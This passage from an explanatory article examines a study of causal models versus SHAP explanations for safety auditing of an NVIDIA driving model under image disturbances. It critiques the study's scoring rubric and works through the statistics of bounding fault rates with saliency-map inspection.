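Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. They applied seven types of disturbance (brightness, darkness, pixel noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a covered sensor) to 1,996 recorded driving clips at several strengths. This produced 79,840 rows of data, 40 for each clip, including one for the undisturbed version. They repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the clips.

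The structural causal model contained a path to the trajectory for only three of the seven types: brightness, darkness and noise. These paths appeared in all ten splits. The other four types never entered the graph at the significance level the researchers chose (α = 0.01). Fog entered at a looser level of 0.05, but motion blur, rain and the covered sensor stayed out even at 0.10.

When Priyadershi and colleagues directly compared disturbed with undisturbed clips, they found that all seven types of disturbance affected the driving, including the three missing from the graph. They attribute the gaps to the statistical test that decides which arrows to keep. The three missing types had smaller effects, and at least 92 per cent of the entries in their columns were zero. A safety engineer who trusted the graph would have concluded that rain and a covered camera were harmless.

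SHAP explained a surrogate model that predicted how far the trajectory would deviate. The surrogate accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in new clips (R² = 0.119), so SHAP was describing a model that had learned little about the deviations. In silent failures, where the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reasoning stayed the same, SHAP put the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9 per cent of the matched cases. The value of this result depends on the number of features, because five chosen at random would include the right one half of the time if there were ten features and a quarter of the time if there were twenty.

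In one silent failure, a change in brightness caused a trajectory deviation of 32.37 m as the car approached a stop signal at low speed. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, below features that mostly described the shape of the trajectory. The causal model had the type of disturbance in its data, but it detected an anomaly in a later variable, which was a symptom. The reasoning trace hadn't changed, which was a condition for including the case. Some part of the trace changed in 48.4 per cent of all disturbed clips with large deviations.

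Incident investigation is one of the three stages for which the rubric lists causal methods as necessary. Investigators of a real crash have no label for the type of disturbance, so Priyadershi and colleagues tested whether a program could learn to identify it from its later effects. The program was right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had always named the most common type (30.8 per cent).

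### Weaknesses of the rubric

The pilot can't confirm the rubric's scores because it shows only that a causal model produces a graph and SHAP produces a list, which is true by definition. Priyadershi and colleagues call this a sanity check and acknowledge that a graph with wrong arrows still gets full marks for containing a causal chain. By the same rule, a randomly drawn graph would too. The rubric can exclude unsuitable evidence, but a high score gives an auditor no reason to believe what the evidence shows.

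The four researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, also scored the methods themselves. They plan to have two or three outsiders score the methods independently and promise to downgrade any verdict that these reviewers contest. No verdict would change if one score moved by one point. Two one-point changes in favour of the best non-causal method would reduce the gap to 25 per cent for incident investigation and 17 per cent for data management, both below the 30 per cent threshold. The gap for hazard identification would fall below it after three such changes. Priyadershi and colleagues describe the threshold as stricter than it is. They equate 30 per cent at a stage with four criteria to two complete reversals from failure to success, which would be four points out of eight, but three points are enough to meet it.

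A more basic objection concerns how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They interpret "cause" in ISO/PAS 8800 as the effect of an intervention, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An engineer might read the same clause as a request for a well-reasoned account of how a fault leads to harm, which a team can write without fitting a causal model. Some of their criteria also go beyond the text. The criterion on effect size is based on a numerical reading of a clause on safety analysis, and the one on confounding generalises from an advantage that the document attributes to Bayesian networks. They concede that other readings would favour causal methods less.

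The classification of SHAP as purely associational is also open to dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020) that the usual version of SHAP does describe interventions, but on the model's inputs. To find the value of a set S of inputs, it fixes them at x_S and draws the remaining inputs R from their ordinary distribution:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

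The second equation holds because a developer can set a program's inputs to any values, regardless of how they are related on a real street. SHAP can therefore measure the effect of changing the "crossing" entry in a surrogate's table. It can measure the effect of removing a crossing from the road only if the surrogate has learned that effect correctly.

This objection weakens the rubric but does not overturn it. If SHAP got full marks for measuring effects, the gap for hazard identification would still be at least 37.5 per cent, because a ranked list does not show which factors influence which. For incident investigation, giving SHAP full marks for separating causes from symptoms could reduce the gap to 25 per cent.

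The rubric also lacks a category for interventions, the simplest causal evidence. The comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips is an intervention because it changes one factor in an otherwise identical clip, though Priyadershi and colleagues treat it as correlational. It found all seven effects, while the causal model found three. Paired edits of the crossing are also interventions. They measure the size of an effect and control for confounding without a causal graph, so a supplier could use them at the stages where the rubric calls for causal models.

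### How many maps would be enough?

A supplier may want to use explanations to argue that faults are rare. Suppose engineers choose 300 frames at random, inspect a saliency map for each and find no spurious cue. If a fault affects a share p of all frames and the map always reveals it, the probability of finding nothing is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the fault affects no more than about 1 per cent of frames.

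Maps don't always reveal a fault, and engineers don't always notice it. If they recognise it in a share s of the affected frames, the upper bound becomes approximately

p ≤ 3 / (300 · s)

If engineers recognise only half of the faults (s = 0.5), the bound rises to 2 per cent. The supplier has to estimate s by planting faults and counting how many the engineers recognise. If they recognise 10 out of 20, s could plausibly be as low as 0.3, which raises the bound to about 3.3 per cent. Even this bound is optimistic if the planted faults are easier to see than the unknown ones.

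The formula also requires independent frames. If the 300 frames come from only 30 streets and the fault depends on the street, the sample behaves more like 30 observations, and the bound is almost 10 per cent even with perfect maps. The bound applies only to the kind of driving the engineers sampled. People on unlit roads without crossings might be the only pedestrians the car meets on a country road at night, but if they appear in 0.5 per cent of the supplier's frames, a random sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of including none of them.

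Much lower bounds become impractical. To show that a fault affects fewer than one frame in 10,000, engineers would need to inspect 30,000 maps without finding it, or 60,000 if they recognise it in only half of the affected frames. Inspecting 60,000 maps at one minute each would take 1,000 hours. Computing them with D-RISE at 70 seconds each would take another seven weeks on one processor.

A performance test gives the same statistical bound with less doubt. If the detector finds all of 300 randomly chosen pedestrians, the supplier can claim a miss rate of no more than 1 per cent without estimating how well engineers read maps. The supplier would do better to spend the inspection time on suspicious frames, such as missed detections and detections with unusually low confidence. That search is more likely to find a fault, but it can't bound the fault rate because the frames don't represent ordinary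 driving.
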